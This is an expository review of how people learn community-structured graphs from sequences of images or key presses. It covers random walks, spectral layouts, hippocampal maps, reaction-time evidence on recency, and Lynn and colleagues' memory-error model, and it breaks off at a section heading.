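# How people learn abstract graphs from sequences, and whether the brain's map of them is spectral

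## Background: graphs, random walks and cognitive maps

Graph learning is the study of how people learn the connections among a set of items they encounter one at a time. In everyday life the items might be syllables, web pages or acquaintances, but experiments usually use meaningless pictures, so that people can learn which ones belong together only from their order. Psychologists measure what people learn from the sequence, and neuroscientists look for evidence of that learning in the brain, mostly in regions that also track an animal's location.

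Karuza, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Process reveals structure*, recruited 60 people online and told them to expect "a stream of abstract images flashed on the screen one at a time". Participants first studied 15 grey fractal images, which the researchers chose because they are hard to name. They then watched a stream of roughly 1,400 images for about 35 minutes, pressing one key when an image was the right way up and another when it lay on its side. A tone sounded after a wrong or slow answer. The instructions mentioned that parts of the stream might come to seem familiar. In a closely related laboratory experiment, Ezzyat and Clements (2024), in *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries*, showed each image for 1.25 seconds, with no gap before the next.

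The order of the pictures follows rules, although to the participant the task seems to be a test of attention with pictures in random order. In the version that matters most here, only four of the other fourteen pictures can follow any given picture, and a diagram that the participant never sees determines which four.

### The graph behind the pictures

That diagram is a graph, which consists of nodes and edges. Each node represents a picture, and an edge between two nodes means that either picture may follow the other. The experimenters' program produces the stream by taking a random walk on the graph. It starts at some node, moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, displays that picture, and repeats. Only the current node affects which picture comes next.

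If a node has *k* edges, each of its neighbours follows it with probability 1/*k*. The transition matrix, *T*, is a table of these probabilities, with a row for each current node and a column for each next node.

Most of the experiments use a graph that Anna Schapiro and colleagues at Princeton introduced in 2013, or one close to it. The graph has three clusters of five nodes. Within each cluster, every node is linked to every other node, except that the two boundary nodes are not linked to each other. Each boundary node is also linked to a boundary node in a neighbouring cluster, so that the three clusters form a ring.

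Every node now has four links. The three inner nodes of each cluster link only to nodes in their own cluster, while each boundary node has three links inside its cluster and one to another cluster. The graph has 30 edges, 27 within clusters and 3 between them. Each row of *T* has four entries of 0.25 and eleven zeros. Researchers call the clusters communities, and they call a graph with dense links within groups and sparse links between them a community graph or a modular graph. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* used a larger graph built the same way, with five communities of seven nodes and six links per node.

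In the 15-node graph, 3 of the 30 edges connect different communities, so a random walk crosses between communities once every ten steps on average, and a visit to one community lasts about ten pictures. These long stays are the participant's main evidence that the communities exist.

The usual comparison is a lattice graph, a regular grid with no groups. *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory* (Lynn, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) used a grid of three rows and five columns whose edges wrap around, so that a walk leaving on the right re-enters on the left. This graph also has 15 nodes, four links per node and a probability of 0.25 on every transition, but all its positions are equivalent.

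Graph distance is the smallest number of edges between two nodes. Two pictures that can follow each other are at distance 1, and the most distant pairs are at distance 4 in the community graph and 3 in the lattice. In principle, people can answer questions about graph distance directly. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, participants judged which of two pictures lay fewer steps from a target picture and were never told whether they were right.

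### Why the equal probabilities matter

Older research on sequence learning used transitions with unequal probabilities. In the classic experiment, which Lynn and Bassett describe in *How humans learn and represent networks* (2019), Jenny Saffran and colleagues played infants an unbroken stream of made-up three-syllable words. Each syllable followed the previous one with probability 1 within a word and 1/3 between words. The infants detected this difference, which is enough to find the boundaries between words.

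The community graph has no such dip. When the walk is at a boundary node, four pictures can come next, three from the same community and one from a neighboring community, each with probability 0.25. Crossings are uncommon over the whole stream only because the walk spends most of its time on nodes with no edge to another community.

Now consider a learner who only counts pairs. For each picture *i*, this learner divides the number of times *j* came next by the number of times anything came next:

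$$\hat{T}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

Lynn and colleagues point out that this is the maximum likelihood estimate and that it is unbiased. The estimates scatter around 0.25 whatever the graph's larger-scale structure. The graph allows 60 ordered transitions, so a stream of 1,400 pictures contains each about 23 times. The learner ends up with 60 estimates near 0.25 and no reason to find a crossing more surprising than any other step.

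A learner could still recover the communities from the table by comparing the pattern of zeros across all 15 rows. But that takes a step beyond counting, and no single row is enough to identify them. Lynn and Bassett conclude from a decade of experiments that people do react differently to crossings. If they are right, something other than the frequency of pairs must be responsible.

Because the walk tends to stay within a community, pictures from the current community have usually appeared more recently than pictures from the next one. People respond faster to things they have just seen, so a slow response at a crossing between communities could come from recency alone, even if they have learned nothing about the communities. Experimenters have to rule this out separately.

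### Slow and fast patterns on a graph

One way to measure how far apart two nodes are is to count the edges between them. Another starts by giving every node a number. Some of these assignments, or patterns, change more abruptly than others between neighbouring nodes. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*, a tutorial by Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012), gives the standard measure of this abruptness, which is the squared difference between the numbers at the two ends of each edge, summed over all edges. A pattern with the same number everywhere scores zero. A pattern that is constant within each community and changes only between communities scores low, because only three edges contribute. A pattern whose numbers keep flipping sign between neighbours scores high.

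The graph Laplacian is the matrix used to compute the measure above. It has each node's number of links on its diagonal and a −1 wherever two nodes share an edge. Its eigenvectors are a set of basic patterns, as many as there are nodes, and any other pattern is a weighted sum of them, roughly as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which is its score on the measure when the pattern is scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Patterns that vary faster across the graph have higher eigenvalues.

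In the 15-node community graph, the constant pattern has eigenvalue 0, the next two patterns have eigenvalue 0.43, and the remaining twelve jump to between 3.36 and 6.20. The two slow patterns at 0.43 distinguish the three communities, while the other twelve mostly describe differences within communities. Apart from the constant pattern, the lattice's slowest patterns have eigenvalue 1.38, and they rise and fall once around the long side of the grid.

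These patterns can also serve as coordinates. A node's values in the two slowest patterns after the constant one give its horizontal and vertical positions. Graph-drawing software uses this method because slow patterns change little along most edges, so most linked nodes land near each other. Drawn this way, the community graph forms three tight clumps at the corners of a triangle. The three inner nodes of each community, which are interchangeable in the wiring, land on exactly the same spot. The two boundary nodes sit slightly away from it, each toward the neighbouring community it connects to.

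The layout from the two slowest patterns can reverse the order of graph distances. Two linked boundary nodes in different communities are at graph distance 1, while two boundary nodes in the same community are at distance 2 because the recipe removed the edge between them. In the layout, however, the linked pair is about 2.6 times farther apart than the unlinked pair.

Similarly, on the lattice, the three nodes in a column collapse onto a single point while neighbours along a row stay apart, even though edges join the nodes in both cases. Such a layout keeps the broad shape of the graph but loses the detail of individual edges. When researchers call a learned representation spectral, they mean that its distances follow the slowest patterns.

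### Maps in the hippocampus

The idea that the brain might hold any such layout comes from work on rats. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), the psychologist Edward Tolman argued from maze experiments that a rat learns something like a map of the maze, not just a chain of left and right turns. Textbooks often treat the article as the point when psychology began to explain behaviour by representations inside the head. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, thinks this reads later psychology back into the text and badly distorts it. Whatever Tolman meant, the claim that later researchers tested in the brain has a more definite origin in recordings from the hippocampus.

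The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe, on each side of the brain, and memory for events depends on it. In 1971 John O'Keefe discovered that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus become active only when the rat is in a particular place. One of these place cells fires in a corner of the rat's box, another near the middle of a wall, and together the places where they fire cover the floor. O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel built on this finding in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, arguing that the hippocampus learns and stores maps of the animal's surroundings.

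In 2005, May-Britt and Edvard Moser and their students found grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus through which much of its input passes. A grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. The Nobel Assembly (2014) gave O'Keefe and the Mosers that year's prize in physiology or medicine for finding what it called an "inner GPS".

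None of this shows that the same cells would respond to fractal images. But a room is also, in a sense, a graph, since each place in it has neighbours, and an animal walking around it experiences a sequence of places. If the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex build their maps from what tends to follow what, they should also be able to map an abstract graph from a walk on it. One proposal for such a map is the successor representation, which encodes each item by the expected number of future visits to every other item, with later visits counting for less.

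Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nearby neural activity by several seconds. Each measurement pools the signal from a block of tissue, typically a few millimetres across, that contains a very large number of neurons.

### Which distance?

A rat's map can take its distances from the room, but fractal images have no physical positions, so any distances between them in a person's head must come from the sequence. A sequence can define distance in several ways. Two images might count as close because one often comes directly after the other, because few steps separate them on the graph, because they share a community, or because the slowest patterns place them together.

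These possibilities are hard to separate on the standard graph. Of its 105 pairs of pictures, 99 either have both an edge and a shared community or have neither. The other six are the three edges between communities and the three erased links within them. An experiment that averages over all the pairs can therefore find a clear effect of the graph but provide very little evidence about which distance produced it.

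Comparing the six awkward pairs isn't enough to distinguish a spectral map from a set of category labels. A person who had only sorted the pictures into three categories would also treat the two boundary pictures of one community as more alike than two linked pictures from different communities. To distinguish the two, researchers must either look for finer gradations, such as whether boundary pictures are represented as closer to the neighboring community than interior pictures are, or use a graph with no groups.

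The brain's map may reflect more than one kind of distance. The recordings in *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* yielded a structure that closely resembled the graph but also reflected how likely each picture was to come up next. So for each experiment, we need to ask which kind of distance put two pictures close together in the learned map, not just whether people learned the graph.

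## Behavioural experiments: event boundaries and reaction times

The simplest way to test whether people have learned the communities is to ask them where the stream seems to break. Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, first showed participants about 35 minutes of pictures ordered by a random walk on the 15-node community graph, with a cover task of spotting rotated pictures. Participants then watched more of the stream and marked the points that felt like natural breaks. They tended to mark points where the walk crossed into a new community.

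Repetition could explain this, since people might mark a break simply because the picture after a crossing hasn't appeared for a while and feels less familiar. Schapiro and colleagues therefore also used Hamiltonian walks, which visit each of the 15 nodes once before repeating any, so no picture repeats during a visit to a community. They concluded that people find the breaks however the walk moves through the graph.

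In Hamiltonian walks, though, crossings between communities are the most predictable steps. After entering a new community, the walk must visit all five pictures before leaving, so when it reaches the far boundary picture it can only cross. Over many such walks, run equally often in both directions, a boundary picture leads across half the time and to each of its three inner neighbours one time in six. The remedy, which Lynn and colleagues later adopted too, is to give each participant one fixed route and run it forwards or backwards at random, so that every picture has two equally likely successors.

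Most researchers studying event perception had held that an event ends where prediction fails. Someone watching a person make tea can guess the next movement fairly well until the tea is made. The sudden uncertainty that follows marks the boundary. Schapiro and colleagues proposed instead that an event is a cluster of items that predict one another. Their graph seems well suited to deciding between the two views because uncertainty about the next picture is the same at every node.

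But that argument only works if people's expectations match the true probabilities. If people underestimate the chance of a crossing, crossings do surprise them, and the older view could still be right. Asking people where the breaks are can't settle this, which is one reason later experiments measured how quickly people respond to each item.

After the main task, Karuza and colleagues asked their online participants to mark breaks and to pick the odd one out of three pictures. Neither test showed any learning. The researchers lost more than a fifth of participants to poor data at this stage, when people were tired and no longer earned a bonus for doing well, so the null results reflect problems with the testing more than a failure to replicate earlier findings.

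### Slower responses at crossings

Kahn, Karuza and colleagues (2017), in *Network constraints on learnability of probabilistic motor sequences*, replaced the pictures with key presses. Participants rested one hand on five keys and watched a row of five grey squares. When one or two squares turned red at the edges, they pressed the matching keys, and the next pattern appeared as soon as they got it right. Five single keys and ten pairs make 15 combinations, which were randomly assigned to the graph's 15 nodes. Each participant completed 1,500 trials.

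The random assignment matters because some key combinations are much harder than others. Pressing two keys took 229 ms longer than pressing one, and practice sped people up by nearly 500 ms over the session. The researchers had to subtract both influences to see any effect of the graph. After this correction, the 30 people who began with the community graph in the first experiment responded 64 ms more slowly on average when the walk crossed between communities than when it stayed inside one (95% confidence interval 29 to 98 ms). Researchers call this slowdown the cross-cluster surprisal effect.

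Lynn and colleagues used the same task but analysed the data more strictly. They dropped the first 500 trials and added a term for how long ago each combination had last appeared. Across 173 people, responses were 35 ms slower at crossings, and the error rate was about 0.4 percentage points higher.

The 72 people who responded to both the lattice and the community graph were 23 ms slower on the lattice. Lynn and colleagues call this difference the modular-lattice effect. A learner who only counted pairs should be equally fast on both graphs. Error rates did not differ between the two.

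The two papers almost certainly share their data, so they are not independent confirmations of each other. The groups in Kahn and colleagues add up to 173 exposures to the community graph, 185 to the lattice and 72 people who saw both, which are exactly the numbers Lynn and colleagues report for their first experiment. Kahn and colleagues had already found faster responses on the community graph than on the lattice, with a confidence interval centred on 24 ms. The 35 ms and 23 ms figures are better estimates from a stricter analysis, not a replication. Lynn and colleagues used new participants for the Hamiltonian and ring experiments they added.

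People also learn which individual items can follow which. In one of Kahn's experiments, the sequence switched after 1,500 trials to a graph in which any combination could follow any other. Participants were 25 ms slower on transitions that the first graph had not allowed. This knowledge of pairs therefore affects reaction times alongside whatever causes the slowdown at crossings.

### How much of the slowdown is recency?

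The main rival explanation for the slowdown is recency. On a long random walk, an item reached by crossing between communities last appeared 25 steps earlier on average, compared with about 14 for an item reached from inside its own community. In the data of Lynn and colleagues, each extra step since an item's last appearance slowed the response by about 1.4 ms. Recency alone would therefore slow responses at crossings by roughly 16 ms, which is a good part of the raw effect but well short of all of it.

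Karuza and colleagues reached a similar answer with pictures. They added to their statistical model the number of trials since a picture last appeared and the number of times it had appeared in the last ten trials. Both predicted response times. With these included, the estimated slowdown at crossings, averaged over random and Hamiltonian walks, fell from 10.9 to 6.3 in the model's units but stayed clearly above zero.

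Corrections like these assume that response time rises linearly with delay. If it actually rises steeply at first and then flattens, the correction leaves in some of the recency effect, which can be mistaken for knowledge of the graph. Lynn and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only trials with the same delay. Among items last seen exactly four trials ago, for example, they compared crossings with steps inside a community. Crossings were slower at every delay they could test except eight trials. They could not test a delay of three, because the sequence would have to pass through a neighbour shared by both ends of the crossing, and linked nodes in different communities share no neighbours. When they instead matched trials on how often the item had appeared in the last ten, the effect held except for items that had appeared twice.

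The modular-lattice effect was less robust. It disappeared at delays of three, nine, and ten or more, and held in only two of the four groups matched on number of appearances. The failure at long delays seems to count against the effect, since recency should matter least there. But in the community graph, the walk has often just crossed between communities when it reaches a long-absent item, so these trials include many of the slow responses, which could hide a real advantage elsewhere.

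Matching the time since each item last appeared also doesn't match the time since each pair last appeared. A walk takes longer to return to a community after leaving it, so more time has usually passed since a participant last made a given crossing between communities than since they last made a given step within one. If their memory for pairs faded with time, they would therefore react more slowly at crossings, even with no sense of a larger structure.

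### Changing the walk

Another way to deal with recency is to keep the graph but change the walk. Karuza and colleagues gave three groups of 20 people different walks on the same community graph. One group saw a random walk, another saw Hamiltonian walks, and the third saw Eulerian walks, which use each of the 30 edges once before starting again. Eulerian walks are more regular than random ones but still spend long stretches inside a community.

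People slowed at crossings by about the same amount on the random and Eulerian walks, but did not slow on the Hamiltonian walks. Karuza and colleagues take this to mean that people need repeated, closely spaced exposure to the links within a community before they form expectations about it. That may be right, but differences in recency could also explain the pattern, because Hamiltonian walks remove most of them. The Hamiltonian walks also did not follow one fixed route, so crossings were more common than other steps from the same picture. Karuza and colleagues acknowledge that people could have learned both the communities and these unequal frequencies, with the two effects cancelling out.

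A better test trains people on a random walk first and then switches to a Hamiltonian one. If they have learned the communities, the slowdown should survive the switch. The results so far do not agree:

| Experiment | When participants saw Hamiltonian walks | Slowing at crossings on those walks |
|---|---|---|
| Schapiro and colleagues | Mixed with random walks, after 35 minutes of random walk | None found |
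| Karuza and colleagues | From the start, with no random walk | None found |
| Kahn and colleagues | 500 trials in a row, after 1,500 trials of random walk | 7 ms, not distinguishable from zero |
| Lynn and colleagues | Eight runs of 15 trials, with random walk before and between them | 36 ms |

Schapiro and colleagues attribute their reaction-time effect to priming, the quicker processing of something seen recently. If people mark breaks on Hamiltonian walks without slowing down at them, surprise is unlikely to be the reason they mark them. Karuza and colleagues reply that mixing the two kinds of walk makes these reaction times hard to interpret, since learning from one may carry over to the other.

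In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, the 59 participants as a group did not slow at crossings on the Hamiltonian walk. However, those who slowed most at crossings on the random walk also slowed most at them on the Hamiltonian walk, with a correlation of 0.8. Relabelling random edges as crossings showed that this correlation was not just a side effect of which keys each person got, so something about the crossings carried over from one walk to the other. The group as a whole may have shown no slowing because the change of walk was too abrupt, or because 500 trials were enough for people to learn the new sequence.

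Lynn and colleagues designed their version to avoid this. Their 120 participants completed 700 random-walk trials and then short Hamiltonian runs, each preceded by 85 random-walk trials to keep the original structure in memory. The slowdown was 36 ms on the Hamiltonian runs, close to the 35 ms on ordinary random walks. But the first items in each run often come from the community that the random walk has just been visiting, so recency still affects the estimate. When Lynn and colleagues discarded everything up to the first crossing in each run, the estimate fell to 28 ms (*p* = 0.043). This is the cleanest measurement of the effect, but it relies on only about two crossings per run.

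How the effect develops over a session should also help separate learning from priming, since only learning takes time. *Human Learning of Non-Markov Structures* (Trach, Carcamo and colleagues, 2025) used this difference in a simpler task with five keys arranged in a ring. For one group of 100 people, the sequence moved to either neighbour with equal probability. For another 100, it kept going in the same direction three times out of four, so the last two items predicted the next one better than the last item alone.

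The first group was faster when the sequence reversed, although reversals were no more likely than continuations. A reversal repeats the key pressed two trials earlier, so this looks like a recency effect, and it stayed about the same size all session. The second group also responded faster to reversals at first, but by the end of the session it was faster on continuations. This shows that people can learn patterns that span more than one step, and that this learning can outweigh recency.

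By this standard, the evidence from the community graph is less convincing. Karuza and colleagues found no change in the slowdown over the session and concluded that people learn the communities very early. Lynn and colleagues got the same 35 ms whether or not they included the first 500 trials, which implies the effect was about as large early on as later. Either very fast learning or priming would explain this. The matched delays and short Hamiltonian runs still make it likely that recency does not explain all of the slowdown, but the case depends heavily on one group's work.

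### Impossible jumps on a ring

On the community graph, people could slow down at crossings just because they have sorted the items into three groups, so Lynn and colleagues also tested a graph with no groups. They arranged the 15 key combinations in a ring and linked each to the two nearest on each side, so that every node again had four links. After 500 ordinary trials, they scattered 50 jumps between unlinked nodes among the remaining 1,000 trials. Twenty jumps went to a node at graph distance 2, and thirty to a node at distance 3 or 4.

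The 78 participants were 38 ms slower on short jumps than on ordinary steps, and 63 ms slower on long ones. In a direct comparison, they were 28 ms slower on long jumps than on short ones (*p* = 0.011). A learner who only counted pairs would find all the jumps equally surprising, because no participant had seen any of these transitions before the jumps began. Category labels can't explain the difference either, because the ring has no categories. People's expectations seem to weaken gradually with distance, even between nodes that aren't linked.

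Recency is a problem here too, because a nearby node on the ring has usually appeared more recently than a distant one. The 28 ms estimate is already corrected for this. But when Lynn and colleagues compared jumps with similar delays, responses to long jumps were significantly slower in only two of seven delay ranges, and when they matched jumps on recent appearances, they found no significant difference. With only 50 jumps per person, there is little data to divide, and they call this part of their evidence tentative.

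Even taken at face value, the ring test does not show which distance people have learned. The two slowest patterns on this graph arrange the nodes in a circle, so a node that is more links away is also further away in the spectral layout. The two measures disagree within the short jumps. Jumps of three and four places both have a graph distance of 2, but the four-place jump is about 26% longer across the circle. If people represented only the number of links, the two jumps should be equally surprising. A difference would count against that idea, but it would not show that the map is spectral, because two two-step routes lead to the nearer node and only one leads to the farther. Lynn and colleagues pooled the three- and four-place jumps.

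### What response times leave out

A response time measures how ready someone is for one item, given the item before it. It doesn't directly measure how similar the two items seem, or where either sits in a larger layout. On the community graph, response times cover only 60 of the 210 ordered pairs of different items. The missing pairs include the two boundary items of each community, so response times on an ordinary walk can't show whether people represent those two as closer together than linked boundary items from different communities.

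The slowdown at crossings may come from preparing a new set of key combinations rather than from surprise. Kahn and colleagues point out that people are also slower when they switch tasks, even if they know the switch is coming, and when they begin a new chunk of a practised sequence. Someone who had grouped the key combinations into three sets might similarly need a moment to prepare the next set. They would then slow down at crossings even if they had no graded map and did not underestimate how likely a crossing is.

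Another difference is that every crossing arrives at a boundary node, while only a third of the steps inside communities do. Kahn and colleagues found that, on random graphs and after accounting for the number of visits, people respond more slowly to nodes that lie on many of the shortest routes between other nodes. Boundary nodes lie on many such routes, so part of the slowdown could come from the node rather than the crossing. Karuza and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the first picture after a crossing with the last picture before it, since both are boundary pictures. However, their comparison is weakened because the picture before the crossing has usually appeared more recently.

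Trach and colleagues caution more generally that simple associations between items can produce much the same behaviour as knowledge of a whole structure. Other tests require more than a quick response. In *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models*, participants spent one day learning graphs of a single type, either with communities or with a regular hexagonal pattern, and were given a graph with new pictures the next day. They could infer links that the sequence had never shown them, although a person could make such inferences from either group membership or a graded map.

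## The memory-error model and its tests

People slow down when the walk enters a new community, although a learner who counted transitions perfectly would have no reason to. To explain this, Lynn and colleagues propose that people try to count transitions but sometimes misremember which item came just before the current one, and that these mistakes blur the learned graph in a way that makes its communities stand out.

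In perfect counting, the learner sees a new item, recalls the item before it, and adds one to the tally for that pair:

$$n_{ij}(t+1) = n_{ij}(t) + [i = x_t]\,[j = x_{t+1}]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item at step *t*, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. On the community graph, dividing each tally by its row total gives estimates near 0.25.

Ordinary forgetting doesn't obviously explain the effect. Lynn and colleagues point out that losing some transitions at random is like having watched a shorter stream, so the estimates get noisier but still centre on 0.25. Their argument is weaker if older memories fade first, because people have usually seen a given step within a community more recently than a given crossing between communities.

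### Crediting the wrong item

Suppose a stream runs A, B, C, D. When D appears, a perfect counter adds one to the tally for C followed by D. Someone who mistakenly recalls B as the previous item adds one to the tally for B followed by D instead. The model assigns a probability *P*(Δ*t*) to reaching back Δ*t* steps too far, so *P*(0) is the chance of recalling the right item. On average, each new item then spreads one unit of credit over the items before it:

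$$\tilde{n}_{ij}(t+1) = \tilde{n}_{ij}(t) + \sum_{\Delta t \ge 0} P(\Delta t)\,[i = x_{t-\Delta t}]\,[j = x_{t+1}]$$

A walk stays in a community for about ten steps, so an item from two or three steps back usually belongs to the same community as the current one. Memory errors therefore mostly strengthen associations between items in the same community, including items that never directly follow each other.

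The model still needs a shape for *P*. Lynn and colleagues assume that the brain balances two costs. One is the average error, *E*, which is the mean number of steps by which memory misses its target. The other is the cost of precision, since they assume that a memory that always lands on the same spot takes more resources than one that could land anywhere. They measure the spread of a candidate distribution *Q* by its entropy, *S* = −Σ *Q* log *Q*, and look for the distribution that minimises

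$$F(Q) = \beta E(Q) - S(Q)$$

The inverse temperature, β, sets how much accuracy matters relative to the savings from being vague. At the minimum, a small change to any *Q*(Δ*t*) that keeps the total probability at 1 leaves *F* unchanged. This requires βΔ*t* + log *Q*(Δ*t*) to be the same for every Δ*t*, so the probability falls exponentially:

$$P(\Delta t) = (1 - e^{-\beta})\,e^{-\beta \Delta t}$$

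At β = 0.3, the right item gets about 26% of the credit, the one before it gets 19%, and the one before that gets 14%. The average error is nearly three steps.

### What "free energy" means here

Lynn and colleagues call *F* a free energy. The term comes from physics, where a system at a fixed temperature settles into the best balance between low energy and high entropy. In the model, "energy" means the average size of a memory error, not the brain's metabolic energy.

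This *F* also differs from the quantity in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, although Lynn and colleagues invoke his free energy principle by name. *Understanding speech in "noise" or free energy minimization in the soundscapes* gives that quantity for the case of hearing:

$$F(Q, o) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}[-\ln p(s, o)] - H[Q(s)] \;\ge\; -\ln p(o)$$

In this formula, *o* is the sound that reaches the listener, *s* is the scene that produced it, *Q* is the brain's current guess about the scene, and *H* is entropy. Lowering this free energy means finding a better explanation of the sound, and the free energy can never fall below the listener's surprise, −ln *p*(*o*). In the memory-error model, *Q* describes only how far back the recalled item was. The model's *F* involves no sensory input and puts no bound on surprise. Both quantities have the general form of an expected penalty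 minus an entropy.

The experiments don't show that the brain carries out either minimisation. The exponential comes from choosing to measure errors in steps, and squared steps would have given half of a bell curve. Experiments can test the shape of the decay, but an exponential can arise without minimisation, because any memory trace that loses a fixed fraction of its strength with each new item also decays exponentially.

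### What the learner comes to expect

An item recalled Δ*t* steps too early actually came Δ*t* + 1 steps before the current one. Over a long stream, the chance of getting from *i* to *j* in that many steps is an entry in the matrix $T^{\Delta t+1}$. The learned matrix is therefore an average over walks of every length, and the sum has a simple closed form:

$$\tilde{T} = \sum_{\Delta t=0}^{\infty} P(\Delta t)\,T^{\Delta t+1} = (1 - e^{-\beta})\,T\,(I - e^{-\beta}T)^{-1}$$

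Here *I* is the identity matrix. When β is very large, the learner makes no errors and ends up with the true matrix. When β is close to zero, every earlier item gets about the same credit, and on a 15-node graph every entry approaches 1/15, or 0.067. The communities stand out in between. On the community graph, the formula gives these values:

| Pair of items | True probability | Learned, β = 0.3 | Learned, β = 0.05 |
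|---|---|---|---|
| Two inner items of one community | 0.25 | 0.183 | 0.113 |
| Inner item and boundary item of one community | 0.25 | 0.163 | 0.104 |
| Linked boundary items of different communities | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.074 |
| Unlinked boundary items of one community | 0 | 0.095 | 0.086 |

At β = 0.3, steps within a community seem about 1.6 times as likely as crossings, which is close to the largest ratio the model can produce. This difference explains why people respond more slowly at crossings. The model also explains why they are slower on the lattice than on the community graph, since the average learned probability of a real transition is 0.119 on the lattice and 0.164 on the community graph.

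The last two rows of the table switch order between the two values of β. When β is below about 0.22, the learner expects an impossible step between the two boundary items of a community more strongly than a real crossing between communities. The prediction for these pairs, the ones that can distinguish different kinds of distance, therefore depends on which value of β describes people.

### Fitting the model to reaction times

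To estimate β, Lynn and colleagues assumed that reaction time falls linearly as the learned probability of the next item rises. For each participant, they found the line and the value of β that best predicted the reaction times, after removing the effects of key combination, practice and recency.

They fitted the model to 358 random-walk sequences from 286 people. Of these sequences, 40 looked error-free, with β effectively infinite, and 73 showed no sign of learned structure, with β at zero. The other 245 had an average β of 0.30. The average slope of reaction time against predicted probability was −735 ms per unit of probability. Multiplying this slope by the difference in predicted probability between steps within a community and crossings between communities, at β = 0.3, gives a slowdown of about 47 ms at crossings, in the same range as the 35 ms they measured.

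The distribution behind that average is very lopsided. Qian, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Human Learnability of Abstract Network Representations*, put the median from the same experiments at roughly 0.05. At that value, the right item gets only 5% of the credit and the average error is almost 20 steps. It is hard to believe that a typical person trying to recall the last key combination would be that far off. Even β = 0.3 implies that people recall the wrong item three times out of four. The formula may still describe what people expect, but these numbers make it less plausible that the errors are literally mistakes of memory.

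Lynn and colleagues compared their model with rival models in which people keep separate, accurate records of what follows an item after one step, two steps, and so on. Each record gets its own weight in predicting reaction times. They note that the largest weight in the three-step version, −135 ms, is much smaller in magnitude than the slope in their own model, −735 ms. This comparison doesn't tell us much, because the blurred probabilities in their model vary over a narrower range and so need a steeper slope for the same difference in reaction time.

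Comparing the models' prediction errors is more informative. On random walks, the memory-error model predicted reaction times more accurately than the one-, two- and three-step versions. It also had the lowest, and so best, score on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. This is good evidence that people combine information over several steps. However, at β = 0.3 about 41% of the weight falls on walks longer than three steps, which none of the other models included. The memory-error model may have predicted better because it includes these longer walks, and not because people make memory errors.

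The result was less clear on the Hamiltonian walks, which limit the influence of recency. The model predicted reaction times more accurately than the one- and two-step versions, but the one-step version, which is plain counting, had the lower BIC. Lynn and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on single transitions during these walks. Each person contributed only about 120 such trials, so a model with an extra parameter was at a disadvantage. Still, the clearest evidence for the model comes from the walks where recency is hardest to rule out. The fitted β was also higher on Hamiltonian walks, averaging 0.61 among the 81 of 120 people whose value was neither zero nor infinite. If β measures how good someone's memory is, it isn't obvious why it should depend on the walk.

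In another experiment, 177 people saw walks on random graphs in which some items had more links than others. The model predicts slower responses just after a well-connected item, since more things can follow it, and faster responses to the well-connected item itself. Both effects appeared, with correlations of 0.23 and −0.10. Perfect counting also predicts the first effect, but not the second. The second could also come from practice, since well-connected items appear more often.

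### A test with tones and syllables

Another laboratory tested the model in a different way. In *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network*, Benjamin, Fló and colleagues (2023) recruited 727 French-speaking adults online and played them about four sounds per second. The 12 tones or syllables formed two communities of six. In two of the three versions, the researchers removed one or two links per item, so some pairs within a community never occurred in the stream.

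Participants listened to the stream for about four minutes and then took a test. In each trial, they heard two short sequences and chose the one that fitted the stream better. One sequence contained only familiar steps within a community, while the other had a different kind of step in the middle. Participants took the test again after more listening, and the main results come from this second round.

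In the version with one link removed per item, people found steps within a community more familiar than crossings between communities, even though they had never heard those steps and had heard the crossings repeatedly. Someone who only counted pairs would show the opposite preference. The memory-error model predicts the preference people showed when β is low, as in the last two rows of the table. The test used isolated sequences, so it avoids the recency problems that complicate reaction times. The effect was only marginal in the version with two links removed. The result supports blurring over pair-counting, but it doesn't show that the learned map is graded, because group labels could also produce it.

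Benjamin and colleagues then compared several models across all three versions. The memory-error model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's choices, better than transition probabilities or communicability, which sums all paths between two items and gives long ones little weight. Hitting time, the average number of steps a random walk takes from one item to another, did equally well. At the β they used, hitting time's predictions are almost identical to the memory-error model's.

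The best β was 0.049, but any value between 0.0001 and 0.1 gave nearly as good a fit. The experiment therefore supports values well below 0.3 but doesn't identify a precise one. In the first round of tests with syllables, people chose almost at random and none of the models explained their answers. Benjamin and colleagues think expectations from French may have interfered.

### Looking for the errors themselves

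Preferences and reaction times show that people blur the graph, but they don't show that memory errors cause the blurring. Lynn and colleagues therefore gave 150 people a standard memory test called the *n*-back task. Participants saw a random sequence of 100 letters drawn from B, D, G, T and V, and said whether each one matched the letter *n* steps earlier. They did this for *n* = 1, 2 and 3.

For each yes answer, the researchers counted the steps between the current letter's last appearance and the correct position, so a correct answer had a distance of zero. The number of yes answers fell exponentially with distance, out to ten steps. The fitted β was 0.32, close to the average of 0.30 from reaction times.

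This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because random guessing with five letters would also produce an exponential. If all the letters are equally common, the chance that a letter last appeared *k* steps ago falls by a fifth with each extra step. Someone who answered yes at random in the 1-back version would therefore produce a curve with β = 0.22. Lynn and colleagues fitted the raw counts, so part of the value they found may reflect the number of letters. Their value also matches the mean from the reaction-time task, but not the much lower median.

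A link between the two tasks across people would be stronger evidence. Of the 150 participants, 88 went on to do the key-press task on the community graph. After the researchers left out people whose β was zero or infinite, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.28 (*p* = 0.047). The model predicts a positive correlation, but this one is weak and only just significant. It might also arise because more attentive people do better on both tasks, even if errors in one have nothing to do with learning in the other.

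### The same matrix without any errors

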